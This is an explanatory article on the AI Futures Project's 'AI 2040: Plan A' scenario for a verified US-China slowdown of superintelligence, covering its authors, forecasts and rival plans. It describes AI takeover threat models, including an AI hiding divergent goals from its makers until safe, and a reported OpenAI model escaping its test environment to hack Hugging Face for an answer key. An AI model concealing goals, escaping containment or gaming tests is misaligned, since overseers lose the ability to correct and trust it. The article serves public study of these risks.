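# AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence

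## What AI 2040: Plan A is and how to read it

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy proposal in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit, published it on July 9, 2026. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that lets each check how the other uses its AI chips. The deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040. The group supposes it would otherwise have arrived about ten years earlier. In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a forecast of how the race to build such systems could end in disaster, and *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do instead.

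The main text is a story published as a website, with audio and PDF versions. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, puts the PDF at 90 pages. The front page of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also lists seventeen supplements, on subjects from the inspection of data centres to the governance of space, and these contain much of the argument. The AI Futures Project keeps revising the site, and added a one-page summary for policymakers in September. Some of the most quoted figures have changed since the launch, so anyone who quotes a number should say which version it comes from. For example, early readers reported that the citizen's dividend, a yearly payment to every American adult, started at $25,000 in 2033, but Hamamoto notes that it now starts at $45,000 in 2032.

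AI 2040: Plan A lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Larsen, who earlier founded an advocacy organisation called the Center for AI Policy, started the project and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director and a former governance researcher at OpenAI, supplied many of the central ideas and drafted much of the story. Dean led the research on verification and built the models of chips and the economy, Halstead led the modelling of hidden AI projects, and Lifland managed the project and wrote several supplements. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, also wrote parts of the text, but he and the team decided not to list him as an author, partly so that he would be free to discuss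 it.

Most coverage presents the plan as Kokotajlo's, but the AI Futures Project calls Larsen the lead author of "a scenario illustrating our recommendation to US policymakers". The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* credits Kokotajlo in its title, and Lawfare introduced the plan to its listeners as "his policy recommendation". Axios' *First look* (2026), the first press report, named both Kokotajlo and Larsen. The authors disagree about dates and odds, so what Kokotajlo says in interviews is his own opinion, and he expects events to move somewhat faster than they do in the story.

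### A recommendation with predictions inside it

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a plan to governments, though the AI Futures Project does not expect them to carry it out. The effects it describes are predictions of what would happen if they did. The earlier *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was only a forecast, and told readers it was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

AI 2040: Plan A contains both recommendations and predictions. The American president's call for an end to the race in 2029 is a recommendation. The economy's growth of about 50 percent in 2032 is a prediction of what would happen given the plan and the AI progress it allows. A reader who finds that growth absurd therefore disagrees with the authors, but they could accept a reader's doubt that any president would make the speech, since Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good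 even to an audience that will probably not listen.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that America in the story has extra foresight and "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. The authors therefore had to make China's consent believable rather than assume it, and Alexander reports that they spent more time on this than on almost anything else.

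The plan depends heavily on its favourable assumption about America. The anonymous blogger hardlyworking1 accepts the assumption in *Executive summary*, arguing that nobody can write a positive vision without letting somebody decide well, but points out that it leaves open where the political will would come from. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan for the authors, complained that in an optimistic forecast it is hard to tell the things to aim for from the things included for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. This answers the complaint, but only for readers who open the supplement, and Ngo was far from the only reader to struggle.

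### Scenario scrutiny and the "least bad plan"

AI 2040: Plan A is written as a story because its authors believe that most proposals for AI policy would fail "scenario scrutiny", their term for writing a detailed and plausible scenario in which a proposal succeeds. They argue that anyone who tries this will find it difficult, and will discover that the plan is less likely to work than it seemed or has worse side effects than its backers admitted. For instance, "America should negotiate with China" sounds reasonable, but the scenario has to cover what happens when Chinese inspectors ask to enter American data centres. In one of the story's rival branches, the talks break down at that point.

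Few people apply the test, and *AI 2040: Plan A* suggests two reasons. Advocates who game out a policy they favour may find embarrassing problems, and gaming out a rival's policy is hard work for little rhetorical gain. Armies, intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic planners do game out their plans. *AI 2040: Plan A* compares its exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, and draws on tabletop exercises and talks with staff at the leading AI companies, policymakers and national security experts. In *Plan A*, a post on further work published the day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote that nobody had publicly gamed out a competing proposal in nearly as much depth. Such proposals stay abstract to fit many possible futures, which makes their trade-offs hard to see. Larsen asked for a set of competing scenarios.

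Writing a plan out year by year probably does more to reveal its faults than to show that it would work. A writer who cannot explain how one year leads to the next has found a gap in the plan, but a writer who can has found only one coherent path, which may still be very unlikely, especially if the writer also advocates the plan. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that a scenario locks in its assumptions and makes a story look more coherent than it is. His objection does not undermine the use of scenarios to find faults, which is the use the authors claim for them, but it is a reason not to treat the smoothness of this scenario as evidence that it would happen.

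The AI Futures Project subtitled its *AI 2040* announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of", and means it fairly literally. It writes in its answers to common questions that "even a good implementation will incur significant existential risk". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even with Plan A in place the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent, and likened this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The project claims only that Plan A is better than sabotaging China's AI programme, a short slowdown by the leading company, or an open race. It is much less sure about an indefinite halt, which it concedes might be better than Plan A. It asks critics to compare Plan A with other actual plans. Alexander reports an even more modest aim, that the plan serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something about AI, voters can ask where it would lead and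 whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

### The terms the plan depends on

AI 2040: Plan A uses "compute" to mean both the specialised chips on which companies build and run AI and the work those chips do. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute that a single H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia provides. Companies use compute for training, which makes or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a customer. Training produces a set of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In the scenario, governments stop training for a time while inference continues, and later they open research to everyone but keep the weights secret.

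A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given step, such as a larger training run. Under Plan A, a company must make this argument to a regulator before taking the step.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI, with each better system speeding up work on the next. Milestones mark its stages, and two of them are defined by what a company would choose to give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder by whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher by a similar choice about research staff. The dates and speeds below come from Hamamoto's account of the scenario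 branch in which the race continues.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date if the race goes on | Speed of AI software research, against today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coders | Early 2030 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Mid 2030 | 25 times |
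| Top-expert-level AI (the authors' "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI) | Better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks | Late 2030 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Early 2031 | 10,000 times |

The whole progression takes about a year, and its last stage, from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence, takes about two months. The announcement post gives 2030 as the year of superintelligence without a deal, but in the branch itself it arrives slightly later. Nearly everything in Plan A is meant to lengthen this timeline, so that people have years at each level instead of the weeks or months they would have in a race.

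### What the authors want to avoid

The proposal responds to two dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI systems have goals that nobody intended and humans can no longer correct them. The authors think AI companies are counting on working out how to control superintelligence as they go. They also expect whoever leads the race to have only a small lead and to be unwilling to use it to be more careful. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that trial and error may not be enough, because a capable system that noticed its goals differed from its makers' might hide this until it no longer needed to, so tests would miss the worst faults. As a small preview, he cited a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Five of the six authors think a race at nearly full speed would more likely than not end in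 loss of control, and the sixth puts the chance at around 40 percent.

The other danger is extreme concentration of power, which remains even if a company solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. A tiny group, possibly one person, would then command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Those systems would lay out options for what to do next, including some that amount to taking over the world, and would faithfully carry out whichever one the group chose.

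Kokotajlo lists these two first among five problems that Plan A should solve. The third is war between great powers, because a country that sees its rival about to gain superintelligence has a motive to strike first. The fourth is job loss. Kokotajlo thinks that approximately all jobs are at risk, and that people would lose political influence along with their wages, since a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to care about them. The fifth is misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, which he considers mostly manageable except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

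### The outline, and four principles

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and all new training stops while inference continues. By the end of that year most of the world has joined the coalition, called the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030, in public, and companies make AI more capable step by step. They stop again in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field. For the next several years, enormous numbers of these expert systems work on alignment under guard and watch one another. In 2040 regulators begin to loosen the limits, people hand over more and more institutions to AI systems they have come to trust, and careful progress towards superintelligence begins.

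None of these years is a commitment. The second pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, and Alexander remarked on Astral Codex Ten that the explosion follows soon after the 2040 handover only "for narrative flow". The early dates may be too late. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 would come about two years after the superhuman AI researcher.

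Four principles govern the restart in 2030 and everything after it:

1. Buy time: the Consortium slows AI progress whenever it needs to in order to have high confidence in safety.
2. Total research transparency: companies make almost all their AI research public, while model weights and customers' inference stay private.
3. Diffuse AI broadly: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single company or government has the best AI to itself.
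4. Reversibility: countries keep the means to undo the build-up, above all by destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

Kokotajlo regards diffusion as mostly a by-product of slowness and openness, since laggards catch up when the leaders are not pulling away and everyone can read the leaders' methods. Reversibility is included because chips accumulate during the slowdown. If the deal failed and nobody had destroyed the chips, countries would resume racing with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they stopped, and the race would go faster than before.

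## How the plan grew out of AI 2027 and when it would be needed

AI 2040: Plan A is the third scenario in a series that Kokotajlo began in August 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. In that forecast, published more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted AI that reasons step by step in text, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after the forecast, which limited what he could say in public. The promised sequel appeared only after he left the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

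That sequel was AI 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research, with its competitors three to nine months behind. According to Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates research engineering by January 2027, and its human researchers stop contributing by June. By September AI does all the research and progress is fifty times faster than when the team wrote the scenario, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year.

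The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, which the team wrote first, the United States and China keep racing, people lose control of the AI, and humanity dies out. The team then wrote a slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In that ending, OpenBrain slows down in time to build AI that does what its makers intend, but a very small group ends up controlling it. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommended neither ending. They aimed for predictive accuracy, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

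### From a forecast to a recommendation

Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours note that millions of people read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. It described two bad futures but no alternative that readers could ask for. The team had hoped to start a conversation about how to reach a better future, and it spent most of the following year writing Plan A as its own contribution.

On the front page of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project gives its best guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. The project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct, but it was unwilling to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship. It preferred to argue for something "actually good" in the hope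 that enough other people would do the same. The project is betting that advocacy can change which options governments have. Someone who thinks those options are fixed would still have reason to back the least bad one.

### Why the default date is 2030

Each scenario has a default date, the year in which AI would take over all AI research if no government stepped in. It is 2027 in AI 2027 and 2030 in Plan A. According to Hamamoto, the team chose a later date to spread its scenarios across the range of dates it considers plausible, rather than to correct the first one. Each date came from one author's estimate. When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo thought the odds were roughly even that events would go at least that fast, and Larsen thought the same about 2030 when work on Plan A began.

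The years in the titles AI 2027 and AI 2040 were never the whole group's forecast. By the time the team finished AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI, the date by which he thought the odds were even, had slipped to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. In November 2025 the team added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year, with medians somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because many later years each have a small chance, and together they pull it back. AI 2040 says on its front page only that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years.

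### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the team calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 100 percent meaning on schedule and 50 percent meaning half speed. Averaging these figures by category gave roughly 65 percent. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent, but seven of the fifteen concerned compute, and the team thought direct measures of AI ability were more informative.

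Some progress was slower than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real bugs in open-source software, the team expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, which put the whole speedup curve behind schedule. OpenAI's revenue beat the forecast, running at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

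The result on time horizons depends on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. At 80 percent reliability, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team published that year, which contained an error.

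AI 2027 also predicted that the leading American companies would be three to nine months apart, but they turned out to be zero to two months apart. This error matters more for policy. A company with so small a lead has almost no time to be cautious before a competitor catches up, so any plan that relies on the leader slowing down by itself looks weaker.

At 65 percent of the predicted pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The team expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasters graded their own predictions and chose the weights, so the exact percentage deserves little trust. Their finding that progress was slower than predicted is more credible, because it went against their own forecast.

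In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from the earlier grade came from a change of method, since the team no longer counted its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slower than predicted. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged its AI companies' work and made compute a high priority by mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of this. The scenario was nearly right about the technical gap, predicting that the best Chinese models would be six months behind when they were about seven. Plan A needs the Chinese government to take superintelligence seriously by 2029, so that government's slowness to act is a worse sign for the plan than the slow progress on the benchmark.

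### How the authors' dates moved in 2026

The authors' forecasts grew longer during 2025. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the shift, and quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray on others who had pushed their dates back "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". The forecasts then turned round. The AI Futures Project announced in the spring that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had brought it forward again. Lifland and colleagues published these dates on August 16:

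| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows them down, so they are fairly comparable to the 2030 default.

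The method the authors trust most starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and his final date is earlier.

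Each of those inputs is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while a survey of heavy users at the company seven months earlier had produced 1.25. Kokotajlo assumed that employees exaggerate, but reasoned that this has little effect on the growth rate unless the exaggeration is also growing.

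The authors also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods use different estimates of the ability an automated coder needs but the same model of how fast ability grows. The authors admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards parameters that confirmed their existing views.

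Lifland uses the same model with his own estimates, and his median is 26 months later than Kokotajlo's. He lengthens the model's forecast to allow for undiscovered errors and possible shortages of training data, though by less than he used to. He has some grounds for adjusting the forecast, because when the team's earlier model put a similar milestone in December 2028, he forecast 2030 instead, which he thinks now looks closer to right. When a reader of work by Lifland and colleagues remarked that their dates were not converging as the deadline approached, Lifland replied that the absolute gap had stayed about the same, and conceded that this was "somewhat concerning". Their forecasts are a poor basis for scheduling a treaty because they differ so much even with a shared model.

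### Whether 2030 still looks right

Several well-placed people now expect AI research to be automated before 2030. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave about even odds that companies will automate the whole research process, not only the coding, by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the same date at 60 percent or more in *Automating AI Research*. These are personal judgements, and both men have long held strong views about fast progress.

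METR's measurements also support an early date. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. If that rate held, models would manage tasks of a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. AI is still behind the AI 2027 schedule, in which models would handle three-week tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, though the comparison is rough because METR has moved to harder tasks. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, so the AI Futures Project now gives this measure less weight than coding uplift.

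In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The trend makes that conceivable, but the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

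Google DeepMind's evidence points towards a later date. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Coding is only one part of research, so a company can automate much of its coding while other parts still limit how fast the research goes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

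METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also gives a later date, using eight parameters where the AI Futures Project's model had 33. It was partly a response to the larger model's fragility. Changing that model's assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on that assumption. METR's estimate dates from February and uses a demanding threshold of 99% automation, so it conflicts less with a date of 2028 or 2029 for substantial automation than the title suggests.

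2030 now looks somewhat late as a default. If the measured trends continued, automation would arrive around 2028. The best reason to doubt that they will continue is that one leading laboratory had, as of October, seen little effect on its overall pace.

### If automation comes in 2028, or in 2035

In the scenario, governments sign the deal about a year before the default date and use that year to count chips and halt training. If the true date were 2028, they would have to sign in 2027 to keep the same margin, before the election that brings a willing president to office in the scenario. A deal signed in 2029 might be too late to delay superintelligence, which arrives about a year after the automated coder in the race branch. A slower takeoff would leave some room, and Lifland's median estimate for takeoff in February was about two years. Even then, much stronger systems would already be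 running when governments halted training, and they would keep running because the deal lets inference continue. Nobody would have had the planned years of practice with weaker systems.

The AI Futures Project recognizes that Plan A might come late. It wants something like the plan "implemented soon because we are uncertain about how much time remains", and it chose fixed years only because a concrete story needs them. The steps could in principle start earlier, but it would be harder to bring forward the political will, which in the story grows out of years of visible disruption.

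A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what the plan's downsides would be if progress turned out slower than expected, and how governments should adapt. The reader recalled that the best preparations for superintelligence may differ greatly from the best preparations for AI as a normal technology, one that changes the economy gradually as earlier inventions did. Another reader objected that a slowdown would hold back useful inventions while other problems, such as falling birth rates and weak productivity, kept getting worse.

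If full automation would otherwise have come in 2035, a deal in 2029 would stop all new training for about a year to prevent something still six years away, and would subject the industry to foreign inspection throughout. The later limits would be less of a burden, because they depend on what AI can do rather than on the date, and would rarely restrict developers if AI advanced slowly on its own. Slow progress would also make the deal less likely, because AI would be unlikely to dominate the 2028 election and few presidents would spend their first months on a treaty about it.

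The first reader guessed that the authors would answer that it is better to mishandle a world of ordinary AI than a world heading for superintelligence, and more or less accepted this. The argument is sound if the danger is anywhere near as large as the authors believe, because a takeover would probably be permanent, while a needless pause could be ended. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely at any date, since they would expect a mistaken deal to delay medicines and growth by years and add very little protection.

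## Choosing between a deal, sabotage, a short slowdown, a race and a halt

In the scenario, a new American president takes office in 2029, when AI is about a year away from taking over its own development. The AI Futures Project describes four alternatives to Plan A as "the main ways the US could respond (or not)". They differ mainly in how much time they provide for safety work and where that time comes from. If the president does little, the result is Plan D, the race. Plan C gains some months by using up the leading company's head start, and Plan B gains perhaps two or three years by sabotaging China. Plan S, like Plan A, depends on a treaty, but it stops frontier AI altogether.

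### How the alternatives unfold

Plan D begins with the president promising light regulation so that companies can innovate. According to Hamamoto, the companies then automate their own research and race one another through the intelligence explosion, calling this "responsible scaling". They publish long documents about each model and brief officials and outside auditors, but they don't slow down. Their software research speeds up from 5 times today's pace in early 2030 to 2,000 times by the end of the year and 10,000 times in early 2031. Top-expert-level AI makes a speed of 250 times possible, at which a month of research covers about 21 years of work at today's pace. At 10,000 times, one day covers about 27 years.

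The authors call Plan D "atrocious" and refer readers to the race ending of AI 2027 for the rest of the story. Besides loss of control and dictatorship, they fear a world war, because China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would all eventually notice that America was about to run an intelligence explosion. Companies in Plan D spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. The authors call a race with less than that "Plan E", which they consider even worse.

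Under Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. A group of middle powers, including Britain, France, India and Japan, pushes for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let them run their own frontier projects. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and America will not admit Chinese inspectors. Just before full automation, the leading American company grudgingly pauses. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they could devote a fifth of their compute to safety and still move faster than China, and the explosion resumes. From there the story follows the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

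Eli Lifland, who wrote the authors' comparison of the plans, distinguishes Plan C from a stronger version, Plan C+. In Plan C, a company voluntarily slows down by at least a month. In Plan C+, domestic regulation creates a slowdown of at least two months, and measures such as export controls hold China back.

The authors consider Plan C better than a race but still bad, because safety teams would be too small, too hurried and too optimistic about their own work to make good use of a few months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures could also slow each step. Together, these delays could take longer than a few months even if each problem were quick to fix.

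In Plan B, the president announces an American-led coalition that will share frontier AI with its members and treat other countries as adversaries. The government merges the major companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project, which the president ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can verify what America is doing and don't get a satisfactory answer. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

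The authors say they have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, since a government that carried it out well might gain more time than Plan C offers. Apart from war, they worry that a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown, which would leave the world with a race, a more concentrated project and an angrier China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the strategic choices around advanced AI, treats the threat of sabotage as a separate strategy, since a threat might restrain a rival without an attack, while Plan B requires successful attacks.

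In Plan S, a president says that "what we need is for nobody to build god", and China agrees to a global moratorium. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. People keep using existing models, and can use roughly twice as much AI as before because companies move their chips from training to inference. By the end of 2030 the coalition covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute and all its advanced chip production. Covert projects appear in many places, but computer scientists come to regard AI research much as biologists regard human cloning. Talented people leave the field, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

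Plans A and S are more similar than the words "slowdown" and "shutdown" suggest. Plan A starts by pausing all new training for about a year. The authors' preferred version of Plan S halts progress for at least three to five years, then lets it resume at a much slower pace than in Plan A.

### Lifland's estimates

Lifland gave numerical estimates for most of these plans in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". The table shows these estimates as Hamamoto reports them. Takeoff is the period from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

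| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
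| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

The last column shows the range of answers from five of the six authors, all except Halstead. The other figures are Lifland's alone. They assume that America attempts the plan from early 2029, and each is his median across better and worse ways of carrying it out. The 42 percent is his estimate of the chance of a great future if governments try Plan A. Hamamoto first reported it as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, then corrected the article. The authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all. Multiplying that by 42 percent gives about a 1 to 6 percent chance that the world adopts Plan A and reaches a great future through it.

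The estimates in the table also depend on the starting date. Kokotajlo thinks it is about as likely as not that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. If they do, a president in 2029 would be starting late under any plan, and the table has no estimates for that case.

Much of the gap between Plans A and D comes from the resources that Lifland expects safety research to receive. He assumes that it would get the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips running for a year and 200 researcher-years of work in a race, but 100 billion chip-years and a million researcher-years under Plan A. That is 200,000 times the computing power and 5,000 times the labour, yet his estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover only about triples. He evidently expects steeply diminishing returns, or thinks that some of the danger would remain however much research was done.

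Lifland also seems to value time gained through sabotage less than time gained through a treaty. He gives Plan B and Plan C+ the same chance of a great future, even though takeoff lasts two to three years under Plan B and a year and a half under Plan C+. Plan B's extra time slightly raises the chance of keeping control of AI, but the risks of war and of a single government project presumably cancel out that gain.

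The authors agree fairly closely about Plan A, with individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover between 70 and 81 percent. For Plan D, under somewhat looser assumptions, the estimates run from Kokotajlo's 10 percent to Greenblatt's 55, so most of the disagreement is about how dangerous a race would be. They are just as divided over Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put its risk of takeover at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. Lifland's table implies 60 percent for the same plan, perhaps because the table covers many versions of Plan C and the branch describes one.

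All five authors who gave odds consider the race the most likely course, though Larsen's 50 percent is twice Lifland's 25.

Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. His caution is justified, because nobody has observed a takeoff and the figures are personal judgements. They also vary between occasions. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at 15 percent, while the supplement's estimates imply a 19 to 30 percent risk from takeover alone. The 80,000 Hours summary of his interview puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, which is a little more hopeful than the supplement. Greenblatt (2025), using an earlier set of plans from A to E, put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, then a ten-year international slowdown, and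 75 percent with almost no safety effort. In the newer supplement, none of the authors, Greenblatt included, puts the risk under Plan A below 19 percent. The two versions of Plan A are not identical, but the difference suggests that any single figure could shift by about this much.

The ranking of the plans is more reliable than the figures if extra years make AI safer. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy, or that no amount of time would solve it, has no reason to accept even the ranking.

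### What ten points of probability would buy

Readers can use the table to estimate the value of advocacy for Plan A. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A and changed nothing else, the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover would rise by 0.10 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points, and the chance of a great future would rise by 0.10 × (42 − 10), or 3.2 points.

The gain depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Kokotajlo gives the race a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover and Plan A at least a 70 percent chance, so by his estimates the campaign adds at least 6 percentage points. By Greenblatt's estimates it adds at most 2.6 points, because he thinks a race would go well more often than not.

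The campaign's benefit also depends on which plan loses the ten points. Politicians willing to consider a treaty with China might otherwise have supported strong domestic rules. If the ten points came from Plan C+, the campaign would add 2.7 points to the chance of avoiding takeover and 1.7 to the chance of a great future.

Ten points is also a very large shift for a plan whose odds AI 2040 itself puts at 3 to 15 percent. The calculation leaves out how much work such a shift would take and what else the campaign might cause. A push for a treaty could end in failed talks, as in the Plan C branch, or alert a government to the importance of AI and lead it to choose sabotage.

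Perhaps the most serious omission is how well a reluctant government would carry out Plan A. Lifland's figure is a median over many ways of implementing the plan, but a government that only just agreed to it might do so badly. A government that adopts Plan A readily is probably more competent than most, and might also have done better than average under another plan. For either reason, persuading a reluctant government could gain less than 4.7 points. Greenblatt is less worried about poor implementation. In comments that thezvi collected, he called the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", since verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves.

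The sum also counts all futures that are not great the same. Lifland's figures for Plan A leave about a 30 percent chance that people avoid a takeover but still miss a great future, which could mean a mediocre world or a permanent dictatorship.

### Whether to slow down or stop

The authors consider Plan S, the halt, the closest competitor to Plan A, but their table gives no estimates for it. They are "sympathetic to Plan S", think it might be better than their own proposal, and list it first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. They still recommend Plan A, mainly because they expect that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and that the race would then resume.

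Lifland puts the risk that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired at roughly 35 to 40 percent within five years, with wide uncertainty. If that risk stayed constant, it would be 8 to 10 percent a year and about 60 percent over ten years. That is bad for a halt meant to last for decades and also for Plan A, whose deal has to hold from 2029 to 2040. The case for Plan A therefore has to be that the world would be in a better position when the treaty failed, rather than that the treaty would survive.

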